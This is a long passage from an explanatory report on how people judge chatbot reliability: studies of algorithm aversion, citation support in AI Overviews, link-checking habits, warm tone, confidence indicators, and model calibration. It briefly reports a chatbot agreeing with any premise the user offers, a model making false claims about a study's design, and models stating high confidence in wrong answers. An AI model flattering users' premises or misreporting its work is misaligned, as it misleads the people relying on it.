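Visible mistakes greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but even then people followed it at least as often as they followed a human with the same record. A human advisor's record made no clear difference to how often people followed the advice. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see AI as more deterministic, so that its past behavior seems a better guide to what it will do next. That would fit the calculator comparison. But human advisors often argued badly even for right answers, and the researchers suggest that people may therefore not have given them credit for being right.

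GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisors even in the first conversation, before it had a track record. When their advisor disagreed with them, 83% of participants with GPT-5 followed its advice, compared with 50% of those with a human. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of advisor they had, although 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 identified it as AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' messages. People may therefore have followed it because its arguments were better, rather than because they thought machines were more reliable.

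### The same advice under a different name

Researchers can separate the effect of a name from the quality of the words by keeping the words the same. In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) did this with dating advice. They first asked 95 online workers and ChatGPT to advise someone in a particular situation. Other people then rated ChatGPT's advice and one worker's answer without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT's advice averaged 6.02 for quality and the human advice 4.98.

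In the next study, everyone read ChatGPT's advice, but some participants believed an online worker had written it. Those who knew it came from ChatGPT rated its quality at 5.41, compared with 5.74 among those who thought a person had written it. They also rated it less effective and were less inclined to recommend following it. The largest difference was in authenticity (5.02 compared with 5.78).

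Naming ChatGPT as the source therefore lowered its quality rating by about a third of a point, much less than its one-point lead when nobody knew the source. This comparison is rough because the ratings come from different groups. Dating advice also has no correct answers to check it against, and it is not obviously a mistake to find advice less authentic when it comes from a program with no dating experience. The study shows that people valued the advice less, but not that they wrongly rejected good advice.

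### Which tasks and comparisons favor AI

Osborne and Bailey also asked people whether they would prefer advice from AI or a human on ten topics, using a scale from 0 (strong preference for AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human), with 50 meaning no preference. The average was 63. Technology and software was the only topic where people leaned towards AI, at 46, while cooking was close to the middle at 54. Health and legal questions averaged 65 and 66, personal development 71, and relationships 81. People seem most willing to accept AI where they expect a technical answer, and least willing where they think life experience matters.

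The source that people compare AI with matters too:

| Task | AI compared with | Which people favored |
|---|---|---|
| Science and probability questions (Jones and colleagues) | Another participant | AI |
| Simple sums (Fabio and colleagues) | "Computer" | ChatGPT, slightly |
| Dating advice with the source named (Osborne and Bailey) | An online worker | The human |
| Explaining nanoparticles in sunscreen | A scientist | The human |
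| Emotional companionship (Zhou and colleagues) | Web search | AI |

In the last row, people favored AI over a list of search results, not over another person, so the result seems to conflict with Osborne and Bailey only in that companionship is a personal matter. The question in the sunscreen experiment was scientific, which might have favored AI, but the alternative was an expert. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the alternative was someone who knew no more than the participant. Because both the task and the alternative vary between these studies, they can't show how much each contributes.

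The topic can also matter more than whether an answer contains numbers or facts. Fabio and colleagues cite research in which people rated news headlines as less accurate when a label said AI had generated them, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. The cited researchers attribute this to readers assuming that AI had produced the headlines without human involvement. Readers who imagine that an editor was involved use a different reference class to judge the same headline than readers who imagine a machine working alone.

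The results may also depend on what researchers measure. The clearest signs of aversion in the table come from ratings, while the strongest sign of appreciation comes from an experiment in which people had to choose an answer. Someone may say they prefer to hear from a human but still accept a chatbot's answer when it is the only source available.

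## Treating the chatbot like a search engine and judging it by its links

People rarely ask whether a search engine is right. They open one of the pages it lists and decide whether to believe that page. About 9% of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected compared AI to a search engine. Someone who takes this comparison seriously treats a chatbot's answer as a summary of the pages it links to, and trusts the answer as much as they trust those pages. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that a cleaner is safe for marble. If it links to an association of stonemasons, he believes it about as much as he would believe a stonemason, but if it links to an unknown blogger, he goes to a stonemason himself.

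Judging each answer by its links can lead someone to trust some answers more than others, which a single comparison for every answer can't do. That would put the tenant in Ben's position instead of Ana's, but only if answers with good links are right more often than the rest. The comparison to a search engine also overlooks that chatbot users read the chatbot's version of a page instead of the page itself.

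### What a link can show

A link can help a reader check three separate things: whether the page exists, whether it contains what the chatbot attributes to it, and whether that information is correct. The tenant's link might lead to a page that doesn't exist. It might lead to a real page where the cleaner's maker calls the product safe for granite but never mentions marble. Or the maker might call it safe for marble and be wrong.

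Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers with links. In 80 cases the linked page supports the answer, and 72 of those answers are right. In the other 20 the page doesn't support the answer, but 12 of those answers are still right. Before opening a link, the tenant should be 84% confident in an answer. After opening it, he should be 90% confident if the page supports the answer and 60% confident if it doesn't.

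Neither figure reaches the 95% he needs to clean the worktop without asking a stonemason. If the chatbot took its answer from the page, it doesn't count as a second opinion, so finding the answer there makes him only as confident as he would be in the page alone. He therefore needs a page that is right at least 95% of the time.

Accurate pages can also support a wrong conclusion if they are only part of the evidence. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the writer Ben Stolovitz, who uses chatbots to find articles for research but distrusts the results. In Stolovitz's experience, ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it — and brings citations." If the tenant asks why the cleaner is safe for marble, he may get links to comments from satisfied customers and none from people whose worktops it ruined.

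### How often the links hold up

A chatbot that searches the web can link to pages it has found, but some links still fail. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites can get AI tools to cite them, describes a study by Allaham and Diakopoulos, who could not collect text from 27.1% of the cited addresses. That figure includes pages that exist but contain no text, so the share of missing pages was lower. Of the 19,154 pages they did collect and classify, a detection program labeled about 16% as AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, but chatbots may sometimes cite pages written by AI.

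The best recent evidence on whether cited pages support AI answers comes from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above some search results. Two research teams measured this and got very different results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split the summaries into single claims and compared each with the cited pages. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations.

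| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 55,393 popular searches | 3,611 health questions |
| Dates | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| What they checked | 98,020 single claims | 12,175 longer statements |
| Share that the cited pages supported | 89.0% | 56.7% |

In the first study, about a third of the unsupported claims conflicted with the cited pages. The pages did not address the rest, at least in the text the researchers could collect. In one example from the second study, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

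The health questions were longer and harder, which probably explains part of the gap. The length of the statements may explain more. Summaries in the health study averaged 283 words and about seven statements, so a typical statement was about 40 words long and could contain several claims. If a statement contains four claims, and pages support each one 89% of the time, independently of the others, they support all four only 63% of the time.

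The 56.7% is also uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%. A program called HallOumi checked the statements and found support for only 47.1% of them. Agnoli and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human readers on 100 statements, found it too strict, and raised the estimate. Oumi, the company behind the program, had earlier put the figure for AI Overviews at 67%. Even at the highest of these figures, readers could not confirm many of the statements by opening the links. Another 20.8% of all the statements in the health summaries were factual claims with no link.

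Researchers usually rate how credible the pages look, because it is harder to measure whether they are right. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in the summaries were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues found the opposite for health. The summaries relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and government health services, though the differences in quality ratings were small. Both results could be correct, because Xu's team rated whole websites while Agnoli's rated individual pages, for example on whether they disclosed their funding.

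### Whether well-supported answers are more accurate

Judging a chatbot by its links works only if answers with better links are more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 grade each summary against criteria that physicians had written for that question. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. Their scores were almost unrelated to how many of their statements the cited pages supported (a correlation of 0.01). Summaries without links scored about as well as those with links.

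In the example of the 100 answers, the tenant would then have learned nothing about accuracy by finding the answer on the page. One possible reason is that Google's model writes much of the summary from memory and then looks for matching pages, but the researchers could not tell whether it does.

But this result is weaker than it looks, because most of the accuracy points the summaries lost were for omissions rather than false statements. A summary can repeat its sources perfectly and still omit a warning that a physician would include, so there is little reason to expect support from the pages to predict this kind of score. Physicians had also written a separate check for factual errors for 861 of the questions, and it found none in 93.4% of the summaries. But where physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries made at least one of them.

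The reputation of the cited websites was not much more informative. Health summaries scored slightly better when their sources met one set of quality standards (a correlation of 0.10) and slightly worse when they met another (−0.05). Xu and colleagues likewise found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether the summary reported it faithfully. Giving links more often does not necessarily make a chatbot more accurate either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 gave links more often than Gemini 3 Pro but was less accurate on news.

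An answer without links is also not necessarily worse than one with them. In the health study, 17.6% of the summaries for the riskiest questions had no links, compared with 6.4% for the least risky. The summaries without links scored about as well as the others, but someone who trusts an answer only as much as its sources would not trust these summaries at all.

### What links do to trust

If links are such a poor guide to accuracy, their effect on trust matters. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers shortened to three sentences if necessary. Some participants saw no links, and others saw one or five, shown as small numbers after the answer. Just over half of the people who saw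 links got the top Google results for the text of the answer, and the rest got random links from other participants' questions.

People trusted answers with links more than answers without them, and five links did not clearly raise trust more than one. Ding and colleagues report that even random links raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

Participants had to hold the cursor over a link's number to see where it led. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links, or about 10%, although 42% of participants did it at least once. A random link looked like a relevant one until someone checked the address, so the lower trust in answers with random links presumably came from people who had looked. When people checked random links, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no links.

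People also gave lower ratings to answers whose links they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that people check the sources they already doubt. But checking could also have caused the doubt, especially when the address had nothing to do with the question. The researchers recorded only whether people looked at the address, so the experiment doesn't show what happened when they read the page.

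The researchers searched for the links after ChatGPT had answered, so even the relevant ones were not the chatbot's sources. Participants had no way to know this. One person interviewed in a later study said a link made it seem as if the chatbot "actually went in and did research."

### Checking the summary instead of the source

Even people who open the links may check only part of what matters. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults use both Google and Bing Chat, an early chatbot that searched the web and listed its sources. The participants first had to advise a friend who was short of money and wanted to buy an expensive juice detox kit. They then chose another question, such as whether children should take Ritalin or whether disposable bamboo utensils are better for the environment than recyclable plastic ones. The researchers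 interviewed them afterwards.

With Google, everyone consulted at least three sources, and 23 people went to official ones such as the health ministry, even when these weren't the top results. In the interviews, 26 said they considered whether a site had commercial interests, and the same number said the author's expertise mattered, but only one person was seen looking up an author.

When using Bing Chat, half the participants clicked the links to check whether the chatbot had summarized its sources faithfully. The researchers call this "representation evaluation." A computer science student found the links convenient for checking what the chatbot had told him. This is a sensible way to catch invented claims, but it misses errors that the chatbot faithfully repeats from a bad page. It also isn't the same as consulting several sources, because the chatbot chose all the pages.

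Twelve participants judged Bing Chat by the kinds of sites it cited, a practice the researchers call "meta-source evaluation." One student was dissatisfied because the chatbot listed news sites when he wanted scientific sources. Another said she didn't trust it because it picked poor sources. These participants relied on what they already knew of a site's name, and nobody who opened a link did so to investigate the source. A familiar name may be some evidence that a page is right, but it doesn't indicate whether the chatbot reported the page correctly.

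Some participants skipped the links. One said she had never thought to look at them, and 12 people trusted the answers because they came from a machine (the machine heuristic). Nobody asked the chatbot how expert its sources were or whether scientists agreed, although the researchers had shown them such questions in a practice session.

Sixteen participants used both Google and Bing Chat to look for information that confirmed what they already believed. A man who opposed all disposable utensils searched Google for the disadvantages of bamboo ones, then asked Bing Chat the same question. This is the problem Stolovitz describes, because the answer would have been one-sided even if every page the chatbot cited was real, accurate and faithfully summarized.

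The study shows that these habits exist but doesn't measure how common they are. All the participants were between 18 and 39, and most had hardly used a chatbot before. They also knew researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful. The sessions took place between June and August 2023, only months after Bing Chat's release. People who now use chatbots every day may check answers less because they are used to chatbots, or check them better because they have seen chatbots make mistakes.

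### Who checks, and whether it helps

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record which pages people visited instead of asking them. In the study, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer on the screen. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong, and the researchers chose at random which ones were wrong. One question asked which man-eating animal was responsible for the most deaths, and the chatbot answered either the Champawat tigress, which is correct, or the mosquito, which doesn't eat people. Every answer came with working links. Participants could also question the chatbot, click a button for a Google search, or use any other source.

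| Source | Used at least once | Used on an average question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages, including search results | 68% | 55% |
| Another chatbot or an AI summary | 41% | 22% |
| A further message to the same chatbot | 40% | 22% |
| Any of these | 87% | 72% |

Participants checked answers much more than those in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, possibly because they had a search button in front of them and knew that the extension was recording their visits. But they reached only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited through the chatbot's own links, because they searched for themselves when they wanted to check an answer.

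Checking was mostly a personal habit. On ordinary web pages, 82 people checked all six answers and 63 checked none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to look elsewhere. People overall were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and those who checked everything or nothing were in Ana's position.

The researchers estimated with a statistical model that a typical participant chose the right answer roughly 70% of the time when the chatbot gave it, but only about 25% of the time when the chatbot was wrong, which is no better than guessing among four options. When the chatbot was wrong, participants chose its answer about 40% of the time. These are averages, and some questions were much harder than others. Participants who generally trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

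People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, while those who visited more ordinary web pages were not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI can therefore be an alternative to searching the web. Their results support this only weakly, because people were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than they usually did. People who consult several AI tools may differ from others in ways unrelated to checking, and those differences could explain their higher accuracy.

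The design also favored a second AI. Because the researchers decided at random when the chatbot would be wrong, a second chatbot was no more likely than usual to be wrong on those questions. Outside the experiment, chatbots tend to fail on the same questions, so a second one is more likely to repeat the mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The design also put web search at a disadvantage. For each wrong answer, the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in search results, so anyone who searched was likely to find pages that supported it. A person checking an ordinary chatbot mistake might get less help from another AI, and more from the web, than these participants did.

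The chatbot was also wrong half the time on questions chosen to confuse it. The experiment is good evidence that people can accept wrong answers even with a search engine one click away, but it doesn't show how often they do this in everyday use.

### A warm tone

Half the participants in that experiment used a chatbot with a warm tone. It opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further, but gave the same facts and links as the neutral version. The warm tone had no clear effect on how much people checked its answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high if its tone was warm.

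Yazan and colleagues emphasize that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers in particular, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. The simpler explanation is that a warm tone makes people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Either estimate could be well off because the sample was small.

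The warm tone did not clearly make people less accurate. This can happen because each question had three wrong options, and people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often chose another wrong one. Most of the people the tone affected probably didn't notice. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its tone, and four of those said it had put them off.

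### What users want from sources

Since people often don't open links, designers have tried adding signs of reliability to the answer itself. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied these "factuality indicators," which include source labels and statements of how confident the chatbot is. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 American AI users and ran an experiment with 5,151 more. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

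In the survey, 94.7% of respondents said they verified AI answers sometimes but not always. Another 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods included searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

The people interviewed disagreed about how many sources an answer needs. One thought a single credible source was enough, and another wanted at least ten good ones. They also had doubts about links. One had followed links to websites that didn't exist, another wasn't sure the chatbot would look up the right information, and a third admitted she probably wouldn't read the sources if she was in a rush.

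They interpreted confidence figures in even more varied ways. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Only the first interpretation matches the *p* in the checking rule, so the same "85%" could lead one person to check the answer and another not to.

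In the experiment, each person saw a screenshot of one answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with either no indicator or one of five: a confidence label, a percentage, a label in a separate speech bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. Answers with source icons alone averaged 3.79, the highest of any indicator, but the differences between indicators were too small to be sure of. Answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62.

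After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a clear difference to their trust, as one would hope, since the result is much better evidence than a label. But the tenant has to decide before he sees the correct answer, so the small initial effect is the one that applies to him.

The experiment could not show whether a good indicator would help people spot mistakes. The researchers gave right and wrong answers the same indicators, so believing more of the high-confidence answers didn't make anyone better at telling which were wrong. Participants also couldn't open the sources, which removed the main reason for having them.

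The people interviewed wanted something more specific than a label, with each source attached to the claim it supports and an excerpt from the page that they could read without leaving the conversation. This would make it much easier to check whether a page supports an answer, so under the checking rule, checking would be worthwhile even when less is at stake. If the excerpt mentioned only granite, the tenant would see at once that it didn't answer his question about marble. Even if it did mention marble, he would still have to decide whether to believe the company that sells the cleaner.

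## Treating the chatbot like a colleague who sounds sure or unsure

Some people who use AI for research trust its answers slightly less than they would trust a colleague's word. They point out that nobody double-checks everything a colleague says, and that knowing something is probably true is enough for most purposes. Others object that colleagues who know little about a subject usually admit it, unless they want to seem knowledgeable, while a chatbot is much more likely to answer anyway.

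This objection is about tone as well as average accuracy. If a colleague says "definitely" when she is almost certainly right and "I think so" when she is less sure, the tenant can sort her answers into two piles like Ben's and know which ones to check. If a chatbot is right just as often but sounds equally sure of every answer, the tenant is in Ana's position. Trusting the chatbot a little less than the colleague doesn't solve this, because it lowers his confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

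The comparison to a colleague works only if chatbots sound less sure when they are more likely to be wrong, and if people notice the difference.

### How users' confidence compares with the model's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. The study used three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions.

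A language model calculates probabilities for the next word, so the researchers could use them to measure its confidence in an answer. If it gave option C a probability of 46% and every other option less, they recorded C as its answer and 46% as its confidence. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true." The model also wrote an explanation of each answer. In the first experiments, 122 people each read 40 explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence.

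The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted answers into groups by confidence, found the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a user gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confidence to 40 answers, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is

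0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A perfectly calibrated user, such as Ana, scores 0. The researchers also measured discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. If ties count as half, Ana scores 0.5 and Ben scores 0.78.

In this table, the first figure is the calibration error (lower is better) and the second is discrimination (higher is better):

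| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 0.10, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.75 | 0.14, 0.78 |
| Users', with ordinary explanations | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.29, 0.60 | 0.17, 0.59 |
| Users', with wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15, 0.69 | 0.23, 0.65 | 0.11, 0.69 |

Users who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal confidence was a much better guide. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration between users and models the calibration gap. This gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, whose accuracy users overestimated, but small for GPT-4o mini.

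The researchers chose many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini was right 63% of the time in the experiment, compared with 85% on a larger sample of trivia, so users who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. This choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both its full set of questions and the selected ones.

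### Longer explanations and matched wording

In further experiments with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "sure," "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, in explanations of different lengths. People's confidence followed the wording, but they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text did not help them spot mistakes, as their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare sentences. Like an expert style or a warm tone, length can therefore raise belief without being evidence of accuracy.

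The last row of the table is an estimate of what would happen if a model sounded sure only when its internal confidence was high. To get it, the researchers kept only the existing ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They did not test this on new participants. They also chose the cutoffs between "sure," "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that gave the best results, so the last row looks somewhat better than it should. But for GPT-3.5, the average result across all the cutoffs they tried was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

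Matched wording did not help people answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most people knew little about the subjects, so even when they realized the model's answer was doubtful, they didn't know which other option was right. The tenant would benefit more, because he can ask a stonemason when an answer is doubtful.

Making a model sound unsure can also change what it writes. GPT-3.5 correctly answered a physics question about colliding carts, but when the researchers asked for a short, unsure explanation, its explanation ended in favor of a wrong option.

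### Whether current models know when they are wrong

Companies often don't reveal a model's internal probabilities, so newer studies usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 multiple-choice questions. It scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better.

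Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence averages a score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. They were not necessarily less accurate, since a model that is right 75% of the time but always gives 100% confidence scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, just ahead of a human volunteer with 0.105.

These scores depend on accuracy as well as self-knowledge, and Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the volunteer. Someone with the volunteer's accuracy who gave 70.5% confidence on every answer would score 0.208, so the volunteer's varying confidence cut the score by about half. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143, and its actual score was only 28% lower. By this measure, the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though one person may not be representative of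 colleagues in general.

Some questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. The better models usually gave about 25% confidence on these, which is equivalent to "I don't know." Current models can therefore indicate that they lack an answer, at least when asked for a number on an obviously obscure question.

Results on more realistic work vary greatly between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, asking each question three times. When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers at least 90% confidence, and about 95% of those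 were right, compared with about 69% of its other 26. A user could have usefully sorted Claude Fable 5's answers by confidence, as Ben does, but not GPT-5.6-sol's.

When the models had to find the evidence among irrelevant documents, only 89% of Claude Fable 5's most confident answers were right. The figures are uncertain because the test was small and the grading program marked some right answers wrong. Those grading errors make the models look more overconfident than they were. Sánchez also reports that Claude Fable 5, while helping with the paper, gave accurate tables alongside three false claims about the study's design, with no obvious difference in tone.

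Other recent results are less encouraging. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that on a narrow task involving an answer written by a 17-year-old, five of six models' stated confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between the models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model someone had asked. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models, like people, are overconfident on average.

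### How the question affects the confidence

The format of a question can greatly affect a model's accuracy and calibration. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested GPT-4o on short factual questions. It got 35% right with a calibration error of 0.45 when it had to produce the answers itself, and 73% right with an error of 0.04 when it could choose from four options. GPT-4o is now old, but this result is a reason to doubt that good calibration on a multiple-choice test such as *ConfidenceBench* carries over to open questions like the tenant's.

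Models also report more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when it appears in the user's message. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found this in every model tested, and the effect made their calibration worse. The paper recommends putting the answer in the user's message before asking for a confidence estimate. The tenant could start a new conversation, write that he has heard the cleaner is safe for marble, and ask how likely that is to be true. He should still not rely too much on the exact figure, because a cutoff that works with one way of asking may not work with another (*Same Answer, Different Confidence*, 2026).

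People rarely ask for a percentage in ordinary conversation, so they rely on phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely." Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use such phrases consistently. They had each model answer a question repeatedly and treated a sentence as confident if the other answers seldom contradicted it. They then averaged this confidence over the sentences containing a given phrase.

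The phrases meant different things in different tasks. GPT-5's average confidence when using a phrase predicted its confidence in new sentences with that phrase to within about 11 percentage points on the same task, but only to within 26 points on other tasks. Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly similar order from task to task, but often mainly because sentences without a hedge differed clearly from the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when the researchers left those sentences out. A user may therefore learn more from whether a chatbot hedges than from which phrase it uses. However, Liu and Cohan measured consistency, not accuracy, and a model can repeat the same mistake. They also told the models to hedge when unsure, an instruction users seldom give. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models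 hedged little because they favored decisive answers over expressing uncertainty.

Training may explain this reluctance. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that most tests reward guessing because they count "I don't know" as a failure. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A colleague who guessed this often would soon lose people's trust. But models trained to admit ignorance may also withhold answers they know.

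### How people infer confidence from speed and other cues

People judge how sure someone is from more than words. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied how they do this with people and machines. In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants watched a series of choices about which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident each choice seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers told participants that another person was choosing in some rounds and a robot in others, but generated the choices and response times for both in the same way.

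Participants thought fast choices more confident than slow ones, and right choices more confident than wrong ones. They also thought the robot more confident than the person, and similar differences appeared in most of the later experiments:

| What participants watched | Confidence of the machine | Confidence of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, with human-like timing | 54.2 | 45.7 |
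| Finding a pattern, with fast and regular timing | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding a pattern, with the machine called a "computer algorithm" | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing which country has more or fewer people | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The difference was smaller for general knowledge than for finding patterns, and there was no clear overall difference for emotions. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people think a machine is confident because they expect it to be accurate. To test this, they showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. When both were later right equally often, people still rated the one that had been better as more confident (58.9 compared with 55.1). Expected accuracy has some effect, but this difference is smaller than those in the pattern experiments, so there may be other causes.

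In another experiment, 52 people made their own choices and could change them after seeing advice. When the advice disagreed with their choice, the odds of switching were about four times as high for advice from an algorithm as for advice from a person. The researchers link this to the confidence people see in machines, but they did not ask these participants how confident the advisor seemed. The participants may simply have thought the algorithm was right more often.

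The machines in these experiments weren't chatbots and didn't explain their choices. But if the results carry over, people may read confidence into a chatbot's answer that isn't in its wording. A fast answer could add to this impression. A colleague who answers at once has often known the answer for years, but a chatbot's speed also depends on things like how busy the company's computers are. The difference between machines and people shrank as participants watched more choices, so experience may partly correct this impression.

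### When hedging helps and when it backfires

The case for hedging is that people rely too much on answers that sound certain. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warned of this danger when models don't express uncertainty. But hedges can also put people off right answers.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and hedges 40 of them. Of the hedged answers, 22 are right (55%), as are 58 of the other 60 (about 97%). If the tenant rejects every hedged answer, he avoids 18 mistakes but loses 22 right answers. He would do better to treat a hedge as a reason to consider a check. He would check only the hedged answers if the worktop were at stake, and accept every answer unchecked if only the coaster were. If the chatbot hedged every answer, he would learn no more from the hedges than from a general disclaimer.

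*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared two ways of placing hedges. When the researchers hedged only statements they knew to be wrong, acceptance of right statements fell slightly, from 79% to 74%. When they instead hedged statements the AI was uncertain about, acceptance fell by 16 percentage points for the wrong statements that were hedged and by 18 points for right statements overall, but rose from 56% to 62% for wrong statements left unhedged. All of these differences could be due to chance. If that rise is real, people may take an unhedged statement to be safe, as they might with a colleague who usually admits doubt.

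People also respond differently depending on where an AI marks its uncertainty. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at spotting its errors. Marking uncertainty on the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty about relations within the answer led people to click fewer links, search the web less, and report relying on the AI more. They may have felt that the AI had already checked the answer for them.

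## Judging the chatbot from a few answers, as one judges a person

People also tend to believe a colleague about things they can't check if she has been right about related things they could. Suppose the tenant keeps the accounts of a building firm. He asks the chatbot some difficult tax questions, knows enough to see that the answers are right, and decides he can probably trust it about marble too.

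Magnus's objection to this kind of test is based on a few exchanges with an old model. Several experiments have since compared what people conclude from an AI's answers with what it later gets right.

### Why the rule works on people

Someone who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at related kinds, and someone who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones. An exam can therefore test a small part of a course and still give a fair idea of how well a student knows the rest.

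Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 70% and 20%. A tutor doesn't know which of the two she is teaching, and thinks either equally likely. She asks one question:

| Result | Chance that this is the strong student |
|---|---|
| Hard question, right answer | 75% |
| Easy question, right answer | 58% |
| Hard question, wrong answer | 33% |
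| Easy question, wrong answer | 6% |

The tutor learns the most from a mistake on an easy question and the least from a right answer to one, but only because both students find the same questions hard. If a third student found the tutor's "easy" questions no easier than the rest, a mistake on one would be no worse a sign than any other mistake.

### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people who have seen an AI get one question right or wrong estimate its chance of getting another right. They call this pattern the human generalization function. For example, someone who sees a model answer a college physics question correctly may expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

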